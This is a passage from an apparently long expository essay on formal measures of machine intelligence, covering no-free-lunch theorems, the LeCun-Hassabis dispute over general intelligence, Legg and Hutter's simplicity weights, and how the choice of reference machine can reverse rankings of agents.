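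Methods can still tie when the weights are unequal. Igel and Toussaint proved in 2004 that all methods tie if and only if functions that are shuffles of each other have equal weight. For example, if 001, 010 and 100 have 30% each and 111 has the remaining 10%, every method still finds a 1 on its first look 40% of the time. Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights generally violate this condition, because a long regular pattern has a shorter program than most shuffles of it.

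Nearly all choices of weights break the tie, but they don't all favour the same method. Wolpert and Macready stress that the mere existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm, and they show that methods tie again if one averages over every possible set of weights. The tie is complete only if ignorance extends to every kind of structure, because even vague knowledge can help. Suppose the values either never fall or never rise from left to right, and the two cases are equally likely. Every starting point then finds a 1 half the time, but a searcher that finds a 0 at one end should try the other end next. That gives a 6 in 8 chance of finding a 1 within two looks, compared with 5 in 8 for trying the middle.

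Sroka tested how benchmark design affects results, using all sixteen 0/1 functions on four points and the 24 possible fixed search orders as the methods. On the full set, the results agreed with the theorem. Sroka then built two new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same functions, and some search orders consistently ranked above others. Given the closure condition, this can happen only if the new benchmarks no longer weight all shuffles equally. The search orders stayed the same and none of them learns or adapts, so the new rankings came from how Sroka built the benchmarks.

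Wolpert and Macready describe a method's average score geometrically, as a measure of how well the method lines up with the weights given to the functions. The average is $\sum_f p(f)\,s_a(f)$, where $p(f)$ is the weight of function $f$ and $s_a(f)$ is method $a$'s score on it. If the weights are all equal, every method lines up with them equally well. Otherwise, the average depends on both the method and the weights, so a high average can mean either that the method suits problems that matter or that someone chose the weights to suit the method.

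### Hibbard's version for agents and environments

Legg and Hutter's agents do more than search, since they can change the environment and repeat an action that worked. Hibbard (2008) found conditions under which a similar tie occurs in a measure like Legg and Hutter's.

Hibbard replaces Legg and Hutter's environments with finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. When the agent acts, the current state and the action together determine the next state, the observation and the reward. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight and value early and late rewards in the same way. Hibbard adds a no-repeated-state condition, under which a machine can never return to a state it has already been in during the test. Under these assumptions, every agent has the same measured intelligence:

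$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}r,$$

where $R$ is the set of possible rewards and $|R|$ is how many there are. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a brilliant agent, a stupid one and a coin all score 0.5.

The proof pairs each machine with another that differs only in the reward it gives for one action in one state. Both machines are on the list and have the same weight. Neither can have been in that state before, so the agent cannot tell them apart until it gets there, and it behaves identically in both. For every machine that gives a high reward at that moment, another gives a low one, so choosing well does not raise the agent's average reward across all the machines.

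A small example shows why the no-repeated-state condition matters. A box has a red button and a blue button, each of which either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0. The four possible boxes have equal weight, and the agent gets two presses. An agent that always presses red earns 1 on average. An agent that presses red first, then stays with it after a 1 and switches to blue after a 0, earns 1.25. An agent that also starts with red but switches after a 1 and stays after a 0 earns 0.75. The box is in the same state for both presses, so the first press gives information about the second. If each press instead moved the box to a new state with unrelated rewards, all three agents would earn 1 on average.

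An average over environments can therefore be informative even with equal weights, as in the box example, where the agent that learns scores higher. It becomes uninformative when the weights also make the past useless for predicting the future.

Hibbard argues that the no-repeated-state condition is less artificial than it seems, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to exactly the same state. But people don't need exact repetition. As Hibbard says, they recognise that a situation resembles an earlier one and predict from the resemblance. The equal weighting of machines makes this ability useless in the theorem, because every case in which the resemblance helps is matched by one in which it misleads. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He proposes generating the environments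 with programs in an ordinary numerical programming language, within upper and lower limits on length. Short programs of this kind tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world often does.

Hibbard did not manage to extend the tie to Legg and Hutter's own formula, because the proof counts every machine, while the formula counts each behaviour once, even if several machines share it.

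### The argument that no intelligence is general

In December 2025 LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, was interviewed on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. His main example was chess. He said humans "suck" at it because they lack the memory to explore enough possible moves. He had made a similar argument in a February 2025 talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called the term AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

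One of the podcast's hosts, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, then joined LeCun and two others in writing up the case at length. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, don't set it out as a formal proof, but it comes down to five steps:

1. A truly general intelligence would have to do well at any computable task, or be able to learn to.
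2. No system with finite resources can do that.
3. So a truly general intelligence is not feasible.
4. People are finite too, and can do or learn only the sorts of task that mattered to their survival.
5. So a definition of AGI that takes human ability as its standard isn't about generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues use these steps to reject most existing definitions. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because it covers all computable environments. Hassabis's definition is a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. They call it inconsistent because it is presented as general but limited to human and cognitive tasks.

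They support the second step with two arguments, one from the no-free-lunch theorem and one from finite resources. They present the resource argument as another way to frame the theorem, but neither follows from the other. The only resource in the theorem is the number of looks, so it would hold even for a searcher with unlimited memory and computing power, while the resource argument doesn't need a uniform average.

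### What the theorem contributes

Goldfeder and colleagues state the theorem as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. This is true over the set of all functions, but being general doesn't require being best at everything. A decathlete may lose to a specialist in each of the ten events and still be a better all-round athlete than any of those specialists.

The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Over all functions, a specialist, a generalist and random choice all get the same average. Specialists do well by exploiting the structure of the tasks they suit, and a generalist can do the same with structure that many tasks share. For example, one rule was best for all four non-decreasing functions. The theorem doesn't establish whether the tasks people care about are more like those four functions or the full eight, which is an empirical question.

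*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more carefully from the same theorem that there is no notion of "general learning" independent of a distribution over tasks. Anyone who calls a learner general has assumed, perhaps without saying so, that some tasks matter more or are more likely than others. The theorem supports this. But the paper also says that once someone fixes a distribution, the problem "loses any claim to universality". That is too strong, since a distribution can give every computable task some weight, as Legg and Hutter's does.

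### What finite resources contribute

The other argument is that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many. As the number of tasks grows, the energy available for each approaches zero.

This assumes that what a system learns for one task is no use for another. Suppose that each of ten tasks needs 90 units of shared learning, such as reading and arithmetic, and 10 units of its own. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 units, while one generalist needs 190. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that tasks can also interfere with each other, which is called negative transfer. A specialist with the same 190 units could also use the spare 90 to practice its single task, and would beat the generalist at that task if the extra practice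 still helped.

With infinitely many tasks, even 10 units each is too much. Some infinite families of tasks require nothing extra for each new task. For example, anyone who has learned long multiplication can multiply any pair of numbers, given time and paper. But for any finite memory, there are computable tasks whose shortest solution is too long to fit. No finite system can do well at all of them, so the second step is correct when it refers to literally every computable task. This follows without the no-free-lunch theorem.

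That still doesn't make Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because it measures intelligence by degree, and a finite agent can have a score without performing perfectly in every environment. Hibbard observed that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. The infinitely many tasks that a finite agent is bound to fail may therefore lower its score very little, depending on the weights.

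Goldfeder and colleagues also cite results that planning is intractable in the worst case. These results explain why no agent can plan quickly and well in every conceivable environment, but they don't show how often the hard cases occur.

### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the main reply, which Elon Musk supported. Hassabis wrote on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of tasks it is learning. But he argued that brains are still extremely general because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, after Alan Turing's idealised computer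 that can carry out any procedure. He also found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

This is an objection to the first step of the argument, since on this view "general" never meant "good at everything computable". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two ideas, because people have neither ability. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

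Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An ordinary laptop with enough extra memory could carry out any computation, and that doesn't make it intelligent. The phrase "given enough time and memory" removes the hard part, which is finding the right procedure from limited experience in a reasonable time. Another paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rejects the link between brains and computers. It argues that mathematics can't adequately model the systems that produce human intelligence, and that machines will therefore never match it. The paper treats human general intelligence as real but out of machines' reach, which is nearly the reverse of LeCun's view that it doesn't exist.

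LeCun's side sets a standard that nothing can meet. A yes-or-no function of 300 yes-or-no inputs has an answer for each of about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations of inputs, and a typical function has no description much shorter than a table of those answers. Hibbard cites an estimate that the whole universe contains at most $10^{90}$ bits of information. So people, earthworms, the largest computers and any other finite mind can handle practically none of these functions. The fraction is that small because the standard counts every patternless function as a separate task.

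The chess example has a similar weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers. That is a fair point about the limits of human performance in one game, but generality is about how many different things an agent can do or learn, and losing to a chess program doesn't reduce that number. Their echolocation example is better evidence, since some animals can echolocate well and people cannot.

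In the paper on "strange intelligence" discussed earlier, Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a definition between these extremes. They treat general intelligence as success at many different goals in many different settings, and deny that it is a single unified capacity. On this definition, generality comes in degrees, and a person is more general than Deep Blue even though neither can do everything. But someone still has to say what makes a range broad, which again requires choosing tasks and weights.

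Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis, too, thought AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, so the two men were not arguing about how good AI already was.

### Do specialised systems win?

Apart from the argument over definitions, Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will not match a specialist at either task. Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one problem. A 2026 conversation with LeCun, published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, also describes the models that work well for proteins as specialised, though it mentions a hope for more generic ones.

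In mathematics and coding, by contrast, the leading systems in 2026 include general-purpose models that also hold conversations and answer questions about almost anything. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, describes such models as strong in both fields, with reasoning that keeps getting more general. Vinyals has an interest in saying so, but breadth has evidently not kept one model from being strong in two demanding fields.

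GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is more precise evidence. Astra is a general-purpose model, and the benchmark's unfamiliar games come close to testing the speed of adaptation that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. However, the model did much worse when the set-up didn't preserve its earlier reasoning.

None of this refutes the prediction as they word it, because they compare systems with equal resources. A direct test would train two models with the same amount of computing power, one only on mathematics and one on everything, and compare them on mathematics. The specialist might well win. But resources are rarely equal in practice. Suppose ten fields can each pay for 10 units of training. A specialist in one field gets 10 units, and a generalist that serves all ten gets 100. If helpful training is equally useful whichever field it comes from, the generalist does better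 in a given field when more than a tenth of its training helps there. The share that helps may be less than a tenth for proteins and laundry, but it could be well above that for mathematics and coding, which both need long chains of exact reasoning.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an important exception for broad systems that specialise internally, for example by sending different queries to different parts of the network. Such systems, they say, could match the specialists. Many large models already work this way. From the outside, such a system is one agent with one policy, and any goal-averaged measure would score it as a generalist. Engineers can therefore learn something from the prediction about how to build a general system, but it gives no reason to think they can't build one.

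### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They say the idea is closest to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but they object to calling it general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

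Measuring learning has an advantage over testing a fixed list of skills, because no such list can be complete and a system can do well on one by preparing for each item. SAI also avoids part of the resource problem, since a system that can learn any of a thousand trades doesn't have to master them all at once.

SAI still requires breadth, however. Exceeding humans at any task they can do is more demanding than Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires only that a system do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. If finite resources rule out an agent that is good at a vast range of tasks, they are also a problem for one that must be able to become superhuman at any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that SAI covers only tasks with human utility, and that this range is small enough to be feasible. That is reasonable, but a defender of AGI could give the same answer.

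Measuring intelligence by speed of learning also requires an average across tasks. One system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, while another does the reverse, so to compare them we have to decide how much each skill counts. An equally weighted average over every possible task would not help, because over all functions, every search method that never repeats an evaluation needs the same number of evaluations on average to find a solution. Goldfeder and colleagues consider only tasks with utility, to exclude infinitely many useless ones. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions of utility but leave the choice to others.

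## Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights break the no-free-lunch tie because they can give different weights to tasks that are shuffles of each other. Almost any other unequal weights would also break the tie, so choosing simplicity weights requires a separate justification.

### How simplicity weights break the tie

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some search methods do better on average than others when each function $f$ has a probability proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, provided there are enough points to search. Mathematicians call this weighting the universal distribution.

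The proof compares functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however many points there are. But there are too few short programs to cover every position, so at least one position needs a program of $\log_2|X|-1$ bits or more, where $|X|$ is the number of points. With about a million points, that is 19 bits. If the function with its 1 at the first point takes 10 bits, it has at least 512 times the weight of the function that needs the longer program, even though both have the same values in a different order.

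These weights also make learning worthwhile. Suppose a switch has turned on a lamp ten times in a row. If every possible future has equal weight, the lamp still has only a 50% chance of lighting next time. But suppose the only two candidates are "always on", which takes 5 bits to describe, and "on ten times, then off", which takes 12. Then "always on" is 128 times as probable, and an agent that has learned the pattern and predicts "on" has a more than 99% chance of being right.

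### Three arguments for favouring simple tasks

One argument is that simple tasks are more probable. Everitt and colleagues start from the common view that the universe is computable. They argue that if some unknown program produced the function a searcher faces, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than all functions alike. If a coin toss determines each bit of a program, a particular 10-bit program comes up about a thousand times as often as a particular 20-bit one, and the resulting functions follow the universal distribution, up to a constant factor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems as absurd in any real situation. It argues that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, without anyone needing to specify what kind.

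The coin-tossing argument still uses equal weights, but for program code instead of functions. This is a more plausible way to express ignorance, though nobody has shown that the world's tasks arise from anything like randomly written programs.

Legg and Hutter argue that applying Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, so a test should reward it. This argument doesn't require the world to be simple. The weights set how much each task counts towards the score, so an agent that expects complicated patterns scores lower by definition. However, if complicated patterns were common, a high score would not help anyone predict which agent would succeed.

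Another, purely arithmetical argument is that an infinite list of environments needs weights with a finite total. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so whatever the weights, the share on environments more complex than $n$ bits must shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. But this doesn't determine where the decline starts, since a designer could give most of the weight to environments of around a million bits and still have a finite total. It also doesn't explain why the weight should halve with each bit.

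Evidence about the world can support or undermine the claim that simple tasks are more probable, but not the other two arguments.

### How simple real data are

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for such evidence in data sets where every item has a label, such as a photograph marked "cat". If the labels were random, a program that produces them would almost never be much shorter than the list of labels. The chance of it being even 20 bits shorter is at most about 1 in 500,000.

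Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels and then used the networks to compress those labels. With ten equally likely labels, writing one down takes about 3.3 bits. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, recording that label takes 0.15 bits. The network also takes up space, so they added its compressed size and the size of the decompression code. The total was still far below the space needed to list the labels directly for most of the tables of data they tried and for two standard image collections.

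They also found that one kind of network can work on very different tasks. They took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to networks designed for image recognition. These networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. The arrangement of pixels in these images was meaningless, but the networks still predicted well on new cases. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the networks' solutions explained most of this success.

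Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than complex ones.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build learning systems. Their evidence against equal weights is strong, but the data sets aren't a random sample of the world's problems, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

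The evidence for Legg and Hutter's particular weights is much weaker. Listing 50,000 labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a network compressed them to a tenth of that, the labels would be much simpler than random ones, but an environment with a complexity of 16,600 bits would still have a weight of only $2^{-16600}$. The experiments are a reason to give little weight to tasks without structure, but not to concentrate the weight on tasks with the very shortest programs.

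### Why the average can be as bad as the worst case

A drawback of simplicity weights is that they can make the average case about as bad as the worst case. Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that if an algorithm's inputs follow the universal distribution, its average running time equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor.

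Their example is Quicksort, a widely used sorting algorithm. It sorts $n$ items in roughly $n\log n$ steps on average if every order is equally likely, but it needs roughly $n^2$ steps in the worst case, typically when the list is already sorted or nearly so. A sorted list has a very short description, so the universal distribution gives it a high probability. The blog Computational Complexity (2004) explains more generally that if an algorithm has only a few worst inputs, they have short descriptions and therefore carry more weight.

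The proof works for any algorithm that always finishes. To find a worst input of length $n$, a program can run the algorithm on every input of that length and keep the slowest. The program is the same for every $n$, so the input it finds always has at least some fixed share $1/c$ of the weight at that length. If $T(n)$ is the worst running time, the average must satisfy

$$\frac{T(n)}{c}\le T_{\text{average}}(n)\le T(n).$$

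The constant $c$ can be large, because it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the worst inputs. If $c$ is 1,000, the worst input adds about $n^2/1000$ steps to Quicksort's average. For 1,000 items that is 1,000 steps, which is small compared with the usual 10,000. Beyond about 14,000 items the added term exceeds $n\log n$, and the average then grows as fast as the worst case.

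### How much a searcher gains

Everitt and colleagues adapted this proof to the search for a function's highest value. For any computable search method, a short program can find a function on which the method does worst by simulating the method on every function. The expected number of points a method must check therefore grows in proportion to the total number of points, as it does for random search, so the universal distribution can speed up the search only by a constant factor.

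The result also holds for search methods that no computer could run, because some functions have a single 1 hidden among 0s. Everitt and colleagues call these needle-in-a-haystack functions. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere among a million points, every method needs 500,000 looks on average, the figure from Igel and Toussaint. Yet such a function is easy to describe. Giving the needle's position takes about 20 bits and stating the rule takes a few more, whereas a typical function with a 0 or 1 at each point takes about a million bits. Needle functions therefore keep a fixed share of the total weight, however many points there are. If that share is at least one thousandth, spread evenly over the positions, the expected number of looks is at least 500 for a million points and 500,000 for a billion.

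A constant factor can still be enormous. A method that reached this limit would be a thousand times as fast as one that needed half a million looks. Everitt and colleagues also stress that their limits may be very weak. For a search method with a 100-bit description, the constant in their first proof is around $2^{-100}$, so for any practical search, the minimum number of looks the proof establishes is less than one. The theorems show how search time must eventually grow, but they don't show that the practical gain is small.

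They also don't limit the gain in Legg and Hutter's score. The number of looks can grow without limit, so even a rare disaster can dominate the average. In Legg and Hutter's score, however, an agent can lose at most 1 unit of reward in any environment, so an environment built to defeat it that has a weight of $2^{-100}$ lowers its score by at most $2^{-100}$.

### Should harder questions count for more?

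Hibbard objects that weighting tasks by simplicity confuses questions with answers. In Solomonoff's theory of induction, a program is the agent's explanation of what it has observed, and by Occam's razor a shorter explanation is better. But in an intelligence test, the program is the question the agent has to answer. Hibbard argues that longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. ARC-AGI-3 similarly gives later levels more weight than early ones.

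Weights can't keep rising with program length over an infinite list of programs, because their total would be infinite. A finite test could still use such weights, for example one that uses Hibbard's finite-state machines and limits their number of states. Another objection to giving longer programs more weight is that they aren't always harder. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment in which every agent gets full marks.

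The best reply to Hibbard's objection is that an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to guess which of the test's environments it is in. If longer programs carried more weight, the test would penalise an agent that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The objection is stronger when agents are told the rules in advance, as in a chess tournament, because extra marks for harder games wouldn't then reward bad guesses about the rules.

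### How far simple environments settle the score

A small advantage in a simple environment can outweigh a large one in a complex environment. If one agent earns 0.001 more than another in an environment of complexity 3, its score rises by $0.001\times2^{-3}=0.000125$. Going from complete failure to complete success in an environment of complexity 20 adds only $2^{-20}$, or about 0.00000095, so the small advantage counts about 130 times as much.

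Hibbard warns that an advantage like this may come from lucky early moves. Since the score averages over chance events, the luck would have to come from the agent's habits. For example, an agent that always tries the left door first has an advantage if the simplest environment with doors happens to reward going left.

Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at 100 or below almost completely determine the score. However, complex environments far outnumber simple ones, which partly makes up for their low weights. Suppose that there are about $2^n/n^2$ environments of each complexity $n$ from 20 upwards. About 2,600 would then have complexity 20, with a combined weight of 0.0025. An agent that succeeded in all of them would gain 20 times as much as from the 0.001 edge. A broadly useful ability can therefore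 outweigh a lucky habit, even though success in a single environment of complexity 20 cannot. All environments above complexity 100 would have a combined weight of about 0.01, so Alexander is right in this example. With a different count of environments, their share could be larger.

Alexander proposes holding an election between agents instead of adding up their rewards. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more in it, and a lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters, no voting rule can meet certain basic standards of fairness unless a single voter decides everything. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet those standards without giving one voter all the power. Each of these rules depends on an ultrafilter, which specifies which groups of voters win.

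This replaces one extreme with another. Under any such rule without a dictator, no finite group of environments can determine the result. Only finitely many environments have complexity 100 or less, so if each appears once on the list, all of them together have no influence. The designer also still has to choose an ultrafilter, and different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently. Logicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of the kind of ultrafilter these rules need, and Alexander accepts that the method is no use for concrete calculations.

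### Scoring without simplicity weights

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They say that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that scientists find both simplicity and complexity, as when elementary particles combine to form molecules, planets and galaxies. They accept that simplicity can matter for practical reasons, such as reducing computation.

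Kolmogorov complexity is exactly defined once a reference machine is chosen, so the charge of vagueness doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter. The galaxies aren't a clear counterexample either, since short rules can generate elaborate structures. But Dominitz and Manski are right that neither reply shows that simple environments are more probable.

They describe three ways to choose when the true environment is unknown. The Bayesian criterion gives each environment a probability and takes the average, as Legg and Hutter's score does. The maximin criterion looks only at each option's worst result. The minimax-regret criterion compares each result with the best that any available option could have achieved in the same environment, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. These criteria were designed for choosing actions, but a tester could use them to rank agents. With two environments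 and three agents, each criterion can pick a different winner:

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Average, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.91** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.4 | **0.2** |
| Agent C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.5 |

Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because it keeps the decision maker as close as possible to the best result in every environment. They don't claim that using it is more intelligent than using the other two.

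Neither maximin nor minimax regret can rank agents over all of Legg and Hutter's environments. Maximin fails because some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is 0. Minimax regret fails because some environments work like combination locks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 only if it enters a particular sequence of 20 moves, each left or right, with no clues along the way. There are about a million possible sequences, so for any agent there is a lock that it opens with a probability of at most one in a million. Its regret on that lock is at least 0.999999. Longer sequences bring this as close to 1 as we like, so every agent has the same worst-case regret.

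To avoid the tie, someone has to shorten the list of environments. Dominitz and Manski regard intelligence mainly as the ability to draw up a realistic list, one that neither assumes false information nor ignores credible information. They admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague. Leaving an environment off the list gives it no influence, so a tester who uses these criteria still has to decide which environments matter.

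### Complexity, difficulty and likeness to the actual world

To weight tasks by difficulty, a designer needs a way to measure it. Legg and Hutter suggest using the complexity of the simplest good solution, but this doesn't work well for needle functions. "Look at point 618,033" is a complete solution that takes only about 20 bits to specify, so the task counts as easy, yet a searcher who doesn't know the position needs about half a million looks on average. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone can't capture how hard a function is to search, and say they don't yet know what should replace it. Another option is to measure how long people or existing programs take, but difficulty then depends on which people or programs the designer picks.

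A weighting can also favour tasks that resemble those in the real world. One way to do this is to use the numerical programming language that Hibbard proposes. Numbers can be close to each other, as 7.1 is to 7.2, while bare symbols cannot, so a language with numerical operations gives more weight to environments where similar actions have similar results.

Changing the language may still not be enough. Suppose that the task of continuing a row of zeros takes 10 bits to describe, and that planning deliveries in a real city takes 10,000 because the program has to include the map. If the tester supplies the map as background knowledge, as Legg and Hutter once suggested, the delivery task might take only 30 bits. Its weight would rise enormously, but the row of zeros would still count for about a million times as much. A tester who thinks deliveries matter more has to weight tasks by how often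 they come up or how much depends on them.

Unlike simplicity weights, weights of this kind can be checked against records of what people need done. But they change as the world changes, and they exclude skills that an agent will never have occasion to use. Alexander imagines a world-champion chess player trapped on the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play another game. Alexander thinks one could reasonably argue either way about whether chess ability is still relevant to the champion's intelligence, but chooses to count it.

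## How the reference machine changes the ranking

Each weight in the Legg-Hutter score comes from the length of a program, which depends on the reference machine. A theorem limits how much these lengths can differ between machines. That limit is enough to keep predictions about sequences reliable when the machine changes, but the ranking of agents can still change.

### A constant number of bits

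Suppose the shortest program for an environment takes 50 bits on machine $\mathcal U$, and we want to describe the same environment on machine $\mathcal U'$. Since $\mathcal U'$ is universal, some program $q$ makes it imitate $\mathcal U$. Placing $q$ in front of the 50-bit program gives a program that works on $\mathcal U'$, so the environment needs at most $50+\ell(q)$ bits there. The same $q$ works for every environment, and another program translates in the opposite direction. If $c$ is the length of the longer translation program, then for every environment $\mu$

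$$|K_{\mathcal U}(\mu)-K_{\mathcal U'}(\mu)|\le c.$$

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant that depends on the two machines but not on the string. Legg and Hutter say that this constant is small for reasonable machines, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no short program prints that string on an ordinary machine, which Müller calls "nice". We can then build a "bad" machine that prints the string when its program is 0. If a program starts with 1, the bad machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the nice machine would. Ordinary programs need only one extra bit on the bad machine, but the nice machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad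 one, because its program has to contain the string. The probability that random program bits produce the string rises from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the nice machine to more than 1/2 on the bad one.

Even a large constant does limited harm in prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine raises this limit by only a fixed amount, however long the sequence runs. With a badly chosen machine, the predictor starts with poor guesses, which the evidence eventually corrects.

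In a ranking, the weights go directly into the score, and no evidence revises them. If changing the reference machine changes the length of an environment's shortest program by $c$ bits, the environment's weight changes by a factor of $2^c$. A change of 20 bits, less than three typed characters, therefore changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Two bits can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 1 in environment X and 0 in environment Y, agent B does the opposite, and they tie everywhere else. If X's shortest program is 3 bits long and Y's is 5, X adds 1/8 to A's score and Y adds 1/32 to B's, so A leads by 3/32. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, B leads by the same margin.

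The same multiplication affects trained systems. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that learn to approximate Solomonoff's method on one machine and are then tested using another. The guarantee on their average performance keeps its form, but the two machines' weights, each scaled to sum to 1, can differ by a factor of up to $4^c$. When $c$ is 10 bits, that factor is about a million.

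### One environment that settles half of the score

Hibbard proved that a tester can pick any environment $\mu$ and build a machine on which it settles half of every agent's score, give or take an amount $\varepsilon$ as small as the tester likes. The machine has three rules:

- The program 1 produces the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between one and $n$ zeros, followed by a 1, never finishes.
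- If a program starts with $n+1$ zeros, the machine removes them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would.

The chosen environment has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs more than $n$ bits, and all of them together weigh less than $\varepsilon$ if $2^{-n}<\varepsilon$. For every agent $\pi$, then,

$$\tfrac12V_\mu^\pi\le\Upsilon(\pi)<\tfrac12V_\mu^\pi+\varepsilon.$$

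With $n=10$, all environments other than the chosen one together add less than 0.001 to an agent's score. If the chosen environment is chess against a weak opponent, with a reward of 1 for winning, Deep Blue scores about 0.5. The simple learner with its table of rewards never wins, so it scores less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter, using an ordinary reference machine, had ranked the learner far above Deep Blue. The ranking reverses even though the agents are the same, the new machine is still universal, and every computable environment still has a positive weight.

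### Heaven, hell and the first move

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far this problem goes. It scales rewards so that receiving the maximum for ever counts as 1. It also lets one environment have any share of the weight below 1, which is possible if every program for an environment adds to its weight, not just the shortest.

In one example, the agent's first action determines whether it goes to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or "hell", where the reward is always 0. This environment has a weight of 0.999, and an ordinary blend of all computable environments has the remaining 0.001. An agent whose first action leads to heaven scores more than 0.999, even if it only repeats that action from then on. An agent whose first action leads to hell scores less than 0.001, however well it would have learned chess, languages or physics.

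A tester can use the same trick against AIXI, because AIXI has the highest score only when the score uses AIXI's own reference machine. The tester finds AIXI's first action and builds an environment in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. If the tester then chooses a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$.

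### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's own behaviour also depends on a reference machine, because the machine determines AIXI's prior, which is how probable it considers each environment at the start. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing.

They start with an ordinary blend of environments, $\xi$, and construct a new environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent does nothing, $\nu$ produces exactly the same observations and rewards as $\xi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays 0 and continues to pay 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

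$$\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

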